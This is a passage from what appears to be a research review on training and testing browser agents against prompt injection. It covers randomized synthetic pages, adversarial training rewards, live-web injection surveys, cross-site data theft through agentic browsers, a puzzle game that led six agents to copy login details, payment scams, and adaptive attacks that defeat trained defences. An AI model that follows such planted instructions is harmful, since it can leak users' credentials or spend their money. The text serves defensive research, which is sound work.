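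The researchers compared this with ranges set by hand on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The table shows the average number of targets reached before a failure, capped at 50. Each robot figure comes from ten trials.

| Ranges | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

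The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well on the robot. A developer who tests an agent only on generated pages could miss a difference that large. But the comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, because the researchers had changed the robot and the simulator without adjusting the hand-set ranges.

The longest-trained policy completed a full scramble of a Rubik's cube in two of ten trials and half a scramble in six. Scrambling a solved cube is about as hard for the robot hand as solving a scrambled one. These trials used sensors inside the cube to track its faces. With cameras alone, the hand completed half a scramble in two trials and never completed a full one.

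The vision model needed randomization to work on real images. Without it, the model misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in real images. Randomization raised the simulation error to 6.5 degrees but cut the real-image error to 7.8 degrees.

Akkaya and colleagues also found that the robot hand adapted during a trial. It took longest over its first few moves, and slowed down again when they erased the network's memory. A browser agent can also work out an unfamiliar shop's menus while using them, but it does so by reading the site, including the review that contains the injection.

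### How many versions are enough?

The best-known measurement comes from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels.

In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. They began to generalize at around 500 levels and needed as many as 10,000 to do equally well on new levels. When agents always played the levels in the same order, they became competent at the early ones but learned almost nothing that helped them with a random sequence.

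By that standard, the collections of generated websites are small. Kar and colleagues made 2,810 sites, and Chae and colleagues trained on 97. But the Procgen agents started with no knowledge and learned from tiny images. A browser agent usually starts as a language model that has already read a lot of web text, so it may need far fewer than 10,000 sites.

A large number of pages can also make the training data seem more varied than it is. Ten layouts, 20 themes, 50 brands and five languages give 50,000 versions of the kettle page, but in all of them the agent has to look up one return period and ignore one review. Procgen is more useful as a guide to measuring the problem. A developer can train agents on 50, 500 and 5,000 sites, keep the amount of training the same, and see how much worse each does on new sites than on those it trained on.

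### An adversary that keeps the level solvable

Random generation rarely produces complicated structures. A program that scatters blocks on a grid, for example, will almost never build a maze. By contrast, an adversary that chooses the hardest possible level can make it impossible by walling off the goal.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED that avoids both problems. It trains three models together. The adversary builds a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

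Regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is an agent's total reward on the level. If the goal is walled off, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward. It gets the most reward from a level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. When agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the adversary's best choice is the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, so the levels gradually become harder.

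The researchers tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed:

| How the training levels were chosen | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| To minimize the agent's reward | 10% | 0% |
| To maximize regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED has a clear lead in these tests, although each figure comes from only 50 trials. But training three models against one another can be unstable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that PAIRED needed several changes to match newer methods that replay useful levels.

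#### PAIRED on web pages

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied a version of PAIRED to websites. The adversary chooses how many pages a site has and fills them from a stock of 40 parts, such as navigation bars, product displays and form fields. Of these, 26 belong to the agent's task and 14 only add clutter. Agents trained this way succeeded more than 80% of the time on some kinds of site they had not seen, but the work covered only navigation and did not include injections.

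The adversary uses ready-made parts because arbitrary combinations of page elements often make no sense. If it put the label "First Name" above the username box, nobody could tell what to type there.

Regret could also serve as the reward for an attacker model. Suppose one agent answers "30 days" and leaves the delivery address alone in 90% of runs, and another does so in 50%. If each safe success counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the attacker's reward is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the attacker covers the returns panel so that neither agent can answer, its reward is 0, so training wouldn't encourage it to make the task impossible.

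But the attacker also gets no reward for an injection that fools both agents every time, which is the attack the developer most needs to find. The developer would have to check separately that the task is still possible, then reward the attacker for fooling both agents.

### Randomizing the kettle shop

In a web page, the random settings would include these:

| Setting | Example in the kettle shop | Does the right answer change? |
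|---|---|---|
| Layout | The returns panel moves below the reviews | No, if the agent can still reach it |
| Theme | Dark background, larger type | No |
| Brand | Another invented shop name and logo | No, unless links now lead to an outside site |
| Language | The whole page is in German | No, if the translation keeps the 30 days |
| Carrier | The instruction moves from a review to the returns panel | Possibly, because the shop now seems to have written it |
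| Placement | The hostile review comes first instead of third | No |
| Wording | A polite note replaces a command | No, if the attacker's aim stays the same |

Some training sets already vary a few of these. For example, WebAgentGuard's grid combines topics with visual styles, and Meta-SecAlign puts each injection at a random position.

Randomization teaches a model to ignore a feature only if the right answer doesn't depend on it. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states this condition formally by dividing each image's properties into relevant ones, x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, e, such as its texture. If the label y is independent of e, training encourages the model to ignore e.

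A page generator can easily break this rule by accident. If pop-up attacks look best on dark pages and the generator puts most of them there, a guard model can learn to treat dark pages as dangerous. BrowseSafe similarly placed injections based partly on the kind of page.

To avoid this, the developer can choose the layout, theme, brand and language before deciding whether the page will have an injection. The attacked page and its clean twin should have the same ones. After the random changes, the developer has to check again that the user's task and the attack are both possible, and discard or relabel the page if either isn't.

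The developer could also widen the ranges automatically. For example, training might start with two reviews above the hostile one. If the agent finishes safely in at least 90% of runs with that number, the software allows three, and if it finishes safely in fewer than 60%, the software goes back to one. This works for quantities such as the number of reviews, the font size or the number of advertisements. The wording of an injection can't be changed in fixed steps, for example from a polite note to forged reasoning, so somebody has to think of each new strategy or train a model to find it.

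### What happens when researchers vary interfaces?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have varied the interfaces that agents use. Most measure how well agents do ordinary tasks, and some test agents without training them.

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, built six simple applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, each with thousands of possible appearances. They tested seven agents on 15 easy tasks in eight variations, which included a dark theme, an ornate font and German text. The success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version, a difference that tests on a single version would have missed. One variation, used to test agents rather than train them, adds what the researchers call adversarial text, the closest any of these studies comes to an injection.

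Training on altered pages doesn't always help. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) changed the styles, zoom level and text size of recorded web pages, then asked models to find a named button or field. Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by three to eight percentage points. Random styles barely changed average accuracy, but they changed the outcome of 14.9% of attempts, with almost as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

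The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models on altered pages. Its accuracy fell, and it fell further when they increased the training set from 6,500 examples to about 25,000. On zoomed-out pages, the model found 77.2% of directly named elements, down from 85.3%, even though it had trained on such pages. Fine-tuning on ordinary pages also made the model worse, so randomization may not be the cause. The researchers suspect their training method, which adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters.

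Ishmam and Marino (2026) report a more encouraging result in *TimeWarp*. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. They trained agents on demonstrations from some versions and tested them on the sixth, which none of these agents had seen. The table shows the share of tasks completed on that version.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the oldest version | Trained on a modern version | Trained on five versions |
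|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 12.9% | 17.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 29.5% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 11.7% | 16.5% | 26.2% |

Training on five versions worked better than training on one for all three models. For both Qwen models, training on a single version was worse than no training. Even with five versions, Qwen3-4B Thinking did slightly worse than before training.

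Part of the advantage may come from more data. The researchers collected 757 demonstrations across all six versions, so an agent trained on five versions probably saw about five times as many as an agent trained on one. The versions also differ in more than colour. Search boxes are in different places, menus appear and the modern shop has pop-up advertisements, so the agent has to change what it does as well as what it recognizes.

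How an agent reads the page matters too. The success rate of one untrained model, Qwen3-VL 8B, varied by 18.8 points across the versions when it used screenshots with numbered elements, but by only 8.1 points when it used the accessibility tree. An agent that reads the tree may therefore gain less from random themes.

In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), an agent trained on generated websites improved at desktop tasks as well as browsing, partly because it kept trying after a first attempt failed. But improving an agent's skills doesn't always make it more resistant to attacks, as ToolHazard's smaller model showed.

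Varied pages can also complicate the scoring of attacks. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), 42 kinds of interface noise led seven agents to complete fewer tasks and behave unsafely more often. If a developer adds clutter only to attacked pages, the clutter rather than the injection may cause some of the unsafe actions, so the matching page without the injection needs the same clutter.

These studies also leave out some of the ways real pages vary. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that research on changing interfaces has focused on artificial or temporary changes. A real customer of the kettle shop might see saved addresses, past orders and recommendations that remain for months.

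Research on injections, by contrast, often doesn't randomize how pages look. DMAST, for example, trains its agent to resist attacks in MiniWoB++. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), MiniWoB++ tasks randomize their details but don't systematically vary the page's appearance. None of the experiments described here trains agents on the same injections with and without randomized pages, so they can't show how much randomization adds to resistance.

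### Where the comparison with robots fails

The comparison works best for incidental cues. Random placement keeps a model from relying on an injection's position, just as random textures kept Tobin and colleagues' networks from relying on an object's colour. Training a guard on attacks in every theme likewise makes it less likely to treat any one theme as a warning sign.

Randomizing web pages works less well against attacks because attackers respond to the training. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy trained in randomized simulations can succeed in the real world under mild conditions, without any real training data. They model the simulator as a set of possible worlds that differ in settings such as friction. A floor's friction doesn't change because a robot has learned to walk on it. An attacker, however, can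 try a thousand wordings, notice which ones fail and switch to a kind of attack the developer never sampled.

Training can still help somewhat outside the sampled range. The robot hand kept turning the cube while wearing a rubber glove, and while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, though it had trained with neither. But an attacker searches for whatever will make an agent fail, and the researchers didn't choose their disturbances that way. CoER's finished agent was much better at resisting the attackers it had trained with than an outside attacker with different goals.

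A developer also can't vary a page's meaning the way they vary friction in a simulation. Any value between two realistic amounts of friction is also realistic, but there is nothing halfway between "returns within 30 days" and "all sales final". The developer can make the page's colours as unrealistic as they like, just as a simulated cube can have a checkered surface and still be a cube. But a page of randomly chosen sentences isn't a shop, so the text has to make sense.

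Even a sensible change to the text can reverse the right answer. If "enter your order number to start a return" moves from the returns panel to a review, it changes from the shop's instruction to a stranger's request. Changing the user's request can also reverse the answer, as with the work emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote. A German translation that turned 30 days into 30 working days would make the stored answer wrong. The developer therefore has to work out the label again after any change to the author, the facts or the user's request, but not after a change of colour scheme.

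This suggests splitting the choices between random sampling and a trained attacker model, such as one from self-play. The developer can draw the theme, layout and brand at random, since there is no need to search for the worst case among them. The attacker can then choose the wording and, within limits on who can write where, the carrier. In the earlier example, the attacker would be rewarded for finding the one combination that always works on Agent A, which random sampling would include only once in every 1,260 pages.

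## How different are the synthetic pages from the live web?

A developer can randomize only the features the page generator supports. The live web has others, such as ads from outside companies, scripts that change a page after it loads, and accounts the user is already logged in to. This realism gap may cause behaviour learned on generated pages to fail on real ones.

Agents trained on generated or recreated sites complete more ordinary tasks on live websites, as the Online-Mind2Web results showed. There is much less evidence that resistance to injections also carries over to live websites. AdvSim2Real tried to train this resistance in simulation, but tested the agents' resistance only inside the simulator.

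### Which differences could matter?

| Generated pages | Live pages | Closest measurement of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short, clean code | Long code full of scripts and tracking | Models fail more often on long page code |
| Few ads or pop-ups | Many, often from other companies | Clutter makes detectors less accurate and agents less safe |
| Prose from one or two models | Prose from many people | Only mixed up with other differences |
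| One short visit without a login | Saved accounts, open tabs and memory | Tests of finished browsers, with no comparison of training methods |
| Injections on about half the pages | Injections on very few pages | Calculations for guard models, but no comparison for agents |

Khodayari and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of long, messy code. In their summarizing test, 20.3% of runs on full HTML ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The error rate was 3.5% on a snapshot of the rendered page and 0.7% on plain text. Software could cut a long page to fit, but might remove the returns panel or the hostile review. A model trained only on short pages has no practice with long pages or cut ones.

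The BrowseSafe and *RealGUINoise* studies both measured the effect of clutter, but neither compared models trained with and without real advertisements.

Scripts can add an injection after a page has loaded. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that does this. Its script waits, decodes hidden instructions and inserts them outside the visible area. A guard that checked only the initial HTML would miss them.

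The effect of model-written prose is harder to isolate. On a generated page, the same model may have written both the honest reviews and the one containing the injection, so they may sound alike. A polished injection might be easier to notice on a real page full of typing errors and slang. PIGuard's failure on a second benchmark shows that unfamiliar surroundings can greatly affect a detector's performance, but the two benchmarks differed in format and subject as well as style.

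### AdvSim2Real: training on predicted pages

In AdvSim2Real, published in October 2026, Hashmi and colleagues train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as a web agent using only synthetic pages. A web world model, WebWorld-14B, generates each new page as an accessibility tree while the agent browses. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the finished run and judges whether the agent completed the task. The researchers keep the weights of the world model and the judge fixed, so every version of the agent faces the same simulator and the same standard.

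#### Tasks that the agent can do half the time

Training has two stages of three rounds each. The first has no injections. A model called the curriculum writes new tasks, each with a goal and a starting page, and earns a reward based on

q = 1 − 2|p − ½|

Here p is the share of the agent's attempts that the judge accepts. The reward is 1 for a task that the agent completes half the time, ⅓ for one it completes five times out of six, and 0 for one it always or never completes. The curriculum loses part of the reward if it keeps proposing similar tasks.

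The purpose is to keep giving the agent tasks it can still learn from, but this works only partly. In one training run, the agent's first update used 300 groups of attempts. In 178 of them, every attempt got the same score, so the agent learned nothing from those groups.

#### The success-flip reward

In the second stage, the curriculum is no longer trained but still supplies tasks, and an adversary is added. The adversary reads the goal and the starting page, then proposes one injection and the step at which it should appear. The world model writes the injection into the next page as a notice in the page's own style. If the injected request is implausible, such as removing the whole site, the world model may soften or drop it.

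An adversary that earned a reward for every failure would get credit for mistakes the agent makes anyway. The untrained agent fails a quarter of the test tasks even on clean pages. Hashmi and colleagues therefore reward only a success flip, in which a run that succeeded without the injection fails with it. They save several clean runs, replay each one up to the chosen step, add the injection and let the agent continue. The adversary's reward is

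R = Σ cᵢbᵢvᵢ / Σ cᵢ − λ(n − 1)/P

For each run i:

- cᵢ is 1 if the judge accepted the clean run.
- vᵢ is 1 if the injection appeared on the predicted page.
- bᵢ is 1 if the judge rejects the attacked run.

Otherwise, each is 0. The last term penalizes repetition. P is the number of valid injections proposed for the task, n is the number of those worded similarly to this one (including itself), and λ sets the size of the penalty.

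Suppose the agent looks up the kettle's return period six times, and the judge accepts five of the runs. With the injection added, the agent fails in three of those five. If the injection appeared on the page in all three and no other proposal resembled it, the adversary's reward is 3/5 = 0.6. The run the judge rejected has no effect on the reward.

Some flips still happen by chance, because the agent doesn't behave the same way every time. Across the final tests with the trained adversaries, 29.1% of the pairs of runs went from success on the clean task to failure under attack, but 5.5% went from failure to success. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the user's task is still possible, so the adversary can earn it when the world model drops a button the agent needs.

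During this stage, the agent's training mixture is meant to contain 50% new attacks, 25% attacks from earlier rounds and 25% clean tasks.

#### Results in the simulator

The test consists of 150 form-filling tasks, such as finding the cheapest item that meets several conditions and entering its details. The starting pages are 18 to 46 lines long. The agent must not change two protected fields or press either of two forbidden buttons, one of which resets the form. In one attack, a notice tells the agent to press the reset button. The untrained agent presses it, while the trained one ignores the notice and finishes the form.

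The table shows the share of tasks that the judge considered complete. The learned adversaries are the three versions saved during training. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger model that was not part of the training.

| Agent | Clean | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After the curriculum stage | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

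Training improved all three results, but two thirds of the gain against the learned adversaries came before the agent had trained on any injections. Without the curriculum stage, the agent still completed 57.04% of tasks under attack, almost as many as with both stages, but only 76.67% of clean tasks. Much of the agent's resistance seems to come from being better at the task, and either stage can improve that.

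The result against Kimi-K3 is the most useful because the agent could not have adapted to Kimi-K3's style during training. The trained agent improved by a clear 7.72 points but still failed more than two thirds of the tasks. The researchers didn't test the agent from the curriculum stage against Kimi-K3, so it is unknown how much of this gain required injections in training.

It is also unclear what the learned adversaries' injections looked like when the agent read them. The exact text they asked the world model to display appeared in fewer than 0.5% of runs, compared with 72% to 81% for Kimi-K3. Their requests probably did change the pages, because the agents completed 41% to 54% of the tasks in which a learned adversary requested an injection and 73% to 76% of those in which it didn't.

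#### Results in a browser

Hashmi and colleagues also ran the untrained agent and the three versions from the curriculum stage in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. A program checked the submitted form. A run counted as a strict success only if every required value was right, the protected fields were unchanged and the agent had pressed no forbidden button.

Strict success rose from 25.56% to 44.44%, and the share of correct values from 52.50% to 73.24%. This is good evidence that skills learned on predicted pages also work in software that the world model doesn't control. But the browser displayed the same 150 generated forms, converted to HTML, rather than live websites, and none of the forms contained an injection.

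The simulator's scores also overstate performance in the browser. According to the judge, the last agent from the curriculum stage completed 79.33% of tasks in the simulator, 35 points more than in the browser. Only about 54% of its successes in the simulator were also strict successes in the browser.

Wrong answers account for much of the gap. On the tasks that ask for the cheapest suitable item, the judge accepted 40% to 58% of the simulator runs, but none of the four versions passed any of its 60 browser runs. During training, the judge also accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042.

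No agent from the injection stage ran in the browser, so the robustness results are not direct evidence about real pages. They show that an agent finished more tasks on attacked pages written by one model, as judged by another model that was sometimes wrong. The second stage added 3.14 points under attack, which is small next to the 35-point disagreement between simulator and browser. The gain might hold in a browser if the disagreement affects all versions equally, but the clean runs can't show whether it does. Hashmi and colleagues say their results don't certify transfer to browser execution, screenshots or unfamiliar websites.

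The researchers could test part of this fairly easily by adding the same notices to the HTML forms, because they already have the program that checks the answers. Testing on live pages would be harder, since those pages have no stored answers and planting injections would require permission.

### What people plant on public websites

Injections in the training sets also contain different requests from those on the live web. The table compares findings from two studies of public sites with the training sets described earlier.

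| Feature | Public websites | Training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with an injection | About 1 in 124,000, according to Khodayari and colleagues | About half in BrowseSafe, WebAgentGuard and WARD |
| Requests for nonsense or endless output | 55% of injections, according to Khodayari and colleagues | Rare |
| Data theft | 13 of 15,387 injections, according to Khodayari and colleagues | Nearly all of BrowseSafe's attacks, and the only aim in DMAST and ARLAS |
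| Injections per page | One on 75.8% of the pages that Unit 42 found, and 24 on one of them | One per task in AdvSim2Real |

#### Aims and wording

After injections meant to cause nonsense output, the largest groups in Khodayari and colleagues' collection are defensive. About 4,100 injections are meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain phrase. Another 1,500 promote a product, site or person.

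Unit 42 found a more harmful mix of injections in its company's records of malicious websites. Irrelevant output was still the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the injections were meant to destroy data and 9.5% were meant to get past automated content moderation. In December 2025, the team found a scam advertisement with hidden text telling AI reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking system.

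Injections on public sites are mostly crudely worded. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 99% simply order the model to do something else, and 43% add language meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Of the injections Unit 42 examined, it classified 85.2% as social engineering, a broad category that includes false claims of authority, and only 2.1% relied on multiple languages. Google also found little sophistication in its scan, and few signs that attackers were using the data-theft methods security researchers published in 2025.

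These injections also change slowly. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. A trained attacker model, by contrast, can replace its strategy within one training run.

#### Where the injections are

The two studies found very different shares of injections that a human visitor could see. Unit 42 classified 37.8% as visible text, but very few in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were visible. Unit 42 looked for malicious sites, whereas most of the other collection consists of messages to crawlers, which site owners have no reason to display. A training set should include both visible and hidden injections, because neither study shows what an agent would encounter on an average shopping task.

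Khodayari and colleagues found that prompt injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular websites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards and shops were exceptions, with higher rates even among some of the more popular sites. WARD's saved pages came from the most visited sites in each category, so its harmless examples probably resemble the safer part of the web.

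Some real traps would be difficult to generate as ordinary pages. Google found a site that tries to send AI agents to a page that streams text forever. A generator that writes complete HTML files cannot produce such a page, so an agent trained on its output would never have to decide when to stop waiting for a page to load.

#### Attacks that ask for money

A few recent attacks are closer to what users of browser agents would fear. Unit 42 found pages with instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to the attacker's account.

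Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from another security company, describes two campaigns in detail. In one, a site posed as documentation for a piece of programming software and used many keywords to rank higher in search results. Hidden text, and data meant for search engines, claimed that a programmer could fix a certain error by buying a $3 licence, so the payment looked like a step in the user's task. Zscaler linked the campaign to ten code repositories. One of the sites connected to those repositories is the shoe blog that Unit 42 had reported.

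Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The agent had no spending limit, and a real product with a confirmation step might have stopped some of these payments.

The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

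In these campaigns, the agent has to pick a site from search results, and it may have to compare two sites that are both presented as genuine. Most of the generated tasks described earlier start on the right site, so they give the agent no practice at either choice. DMAST and ARLAS also count only leaks of personal data as successful attacks, so they don't directly train an agent to refuse a fraudulent payment.

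A training set copied from the public web would still be weak, because so few of its injections would be attempts to steal anything. The recent campaigns are more useful as models for new scenarios in which the attacker wants money and controls how the agent finds the page.

### Logged-in users and several sites at once

A generated shop usually puts everything an attack needs on one site. In a real browser, the injected text may be on one site and what the attacker wants to steal on another.

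Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. If someone opens a malicious page in one tab and their bank account in the next, the malicious page can't read the bank's page. The policy also covers frames, which display a page from one site inside a page from another. Many advertisements are shown in frames.

An AI agent can weaken this protection because it reads pages on the user's behalf. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode. They built small websites and asked each agent to do simple tasks on them.

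| What the agent read | Products |
|---|---|
| Frames from other sites | Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Comet |
| Other sites' tabs, without asking first | Edge with Copilot |
| Pages as they appear to a logged-in user | All seven |
| Hidden HTML elements | Atlas, Claude for Chrome |

Atlas appears in the last row both with and without agent mode. The researchers carried out a full cross-site data theft only in Atlas's agent mode. For the other three products that read frames, they showed that the same attack would be possible if an injection succeeded. They didn't try to write sophisticated injections, so the results show which data an agent can reach rather than how often an attacker would get it.

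An attack of this kind could happen in the kettle shop if the customer were logged in. The page would show the customer's saved address, and a frame below it would hold an advertisement from another site. The advertisement could contain a hidden instruction for the agent to include the whole page in its summary and enter that summary into a form inside the frame. This could happen even if the shop's owner had done nothing wrong and all the reviews were genuine.

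If a generator writes the shop and its advertisement as a single HTML file, they have the same origin. The agent still learns to ignore the advertisement's request, but it gets no practice in keeping one site's information from another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's table of hidden elements also helps in deciding where to plant injections, because an agent would learn very little from injections in hidden elements if the product never passed them on.

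An agent's memory can carry an attack beyond the visit in which the agent first read it. In a University of Washington account of the study, Roesner says some agents mixed information from different sites, probably while compressing their memory. An instruction from a stranger's post could then lose the label showing its source. A July 2026 preprint from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reported that instructions planted in agents' memory files could affect both current and later sessions, with results that varied by system, model and goal. A training record that ends after one task can't include the later session.

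#### A game that changes the rules

LayerX, a browser-security company, described another situation missing from the synthetic pages in June 2026. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle game and asked agents to win it. The puzzle rewarded answers that were plainly wrong, so the agents had to accept that normal rules didn't apply. The last step told them to go to a code repository where the user was logged in and copy out login details.

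All six products LayerX tested did so: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude plugin for Chrome. The researchers had put the file with the login details there for the test. LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists the problem as fixed in Atlas, but Anthropic's attempted patch failed. LayerX doesn't say how many times it tried each product, so we know that the attack could work but not how often.

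This attack is hard to turn into a normal training record because the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. Following the game's odd rules is part of the user's task until the game requests the login details. Removing every instruction to make a clean twin would also remove the game. A better twin would keep the puzzle and replace only the last step with something harmless, so that the agent learns to refuse the theft but still play.

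The attack also builds up over several pages. AdvSim2Real allows only one injection per task, so it can't represent a series of harmless requests that prepares the agent for a dangerous one. CoER comes closer because its attacker can plant several injections during a task.

Developers could build such situations from existing parts. They could run two generated sites on different addresses, log the agent in to one and give the attacker control of the other. A program could then check whether information from the first site reached the second. The extra work is keeping both sites, the login and the agent's memory consistent through a longer task.

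### Why most alarms could be false

Training sets contain far more injections than the live web, and this changes the meaning of a guard's alarm. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of clean pages. Out of a million pages:

- 100 contain an injection, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

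The detector raises 10,098 alarms, and only 99 of them are correct, or about 1%. The general formula is

P(injection | alarm) = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where π is the share of pages with an injection, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean pages that it flags. The same detector looks very different as π changes:

| Pages with an injection | Alarms that are correct |
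|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in most training sets | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 124,000, as in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl | 0.08% |

Such a detector still catches 99 of the 100 injections. How much its false alarms matter depends on how the agent responds to them. If the agent only asks for confirmation before spending money, one unnecessary question per hundred pages may be acceptable. If it abandons the page, users will probably turn the detector off.

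A lower false-alarm rate helps, but when injections are rare, even a rate below 1% can leave most alarms wrong. WARD flagged 0.26% of the steps in WebArena. If it also caught 99.6% of injections, as in its own test, and 1 page in 10,000 were injected, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the detector in the example could flag only about 1 clean page in 10,000.

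Current test sets are too small to confirm a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. If a detector raises no false alarms on N clean pages, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/N, so they would need around 30,000 clean pages without a false alarm. WARD's test set has 1,500 clean pages and BrowseSafe's has 1,845.

The clean pages must also include the harmless text that a detector is most likely to mistake for an injection. When Google ran a simple search for injections, most of the matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about them. Even Unit 42's report opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and flagging that instruction would be a false alarm.

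A developer can correct for the training mixture when setting the guard's threshold. If a guard trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pages outputs odds of 999 to 1 that a page contains an injection, but only 1 in 10,000 live pages is attacked, dividing those odds by 9,999 gives about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. The correction works only if the guard's odds are accurate for the training mixture and live pages otherwise resemble the training pages.

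A second check on flagged pages can help more. Another detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 1% to about 50% if the two detectors' errors were independent. In practice, both might wrongly flag the same article about prompt injection. Google's scan used more varied checks. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place, and then had people review the results.

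The rate for a real user could be much higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. The injected pages in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts they searched, so most users would never visit one of them by chance. But the payment scam Zscaler reported used search results to reach people with a particular programming problem, and anyone can send an injection directly to an inbox. A developer whose browser is in daily use would have to measure the share of injected pages separately for search results, email and ordinary browsing.

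Too many attacks in training could make an agent that acts without a separate guard suspicious of harmless pages. This didn't happen in AdvSim2Real, where about three quarters of the second stage's tasks were meant to contain attacks, yet the agent's completion rate on tasks without attacks still rose by two points. AdvSim2Real didn't train another version with fewer attacks, so a different mixture might have worked better.

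## How well do agents trained this way resist attacks in testing and in use?

Prewritten injections succeed against the best browser agents of 2026 in fewer than 4% of attempts, and almost never when other safeguards are running. But trained defences have failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who keep revising the injection. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for current products, including results with and without its other safeguards.

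### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They followed each defence's original test and chose whichever of four kinds of attacker seemed most likely to succeed. The first kind calculates changes to the text from the model's internal values, the second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the third is a search program that repeatedly alters its most promising attempts. The fourth is people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

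The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence would hold, not how much it would cost to break. These are their results for the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions or markers | Above 95% |
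| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a hidden test | Every case tested |

The Meta-SecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed injections, so the change of attacker raised the rate by 94 points. The result for StruQ is less worrying for browser agents, because the attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase. The 96% is the success rate of a search that could revise its text many times, so it doesn't measure the chance that a single injection works. The success rate against a defence evidently depends on the attack, since six other adaptive attacks succeeded only 12.5% of the time in He and colleagues' tests of a Qwen model with Meta-SecAlign training.

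Automated attackers can also miss weaknesses that people find. The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

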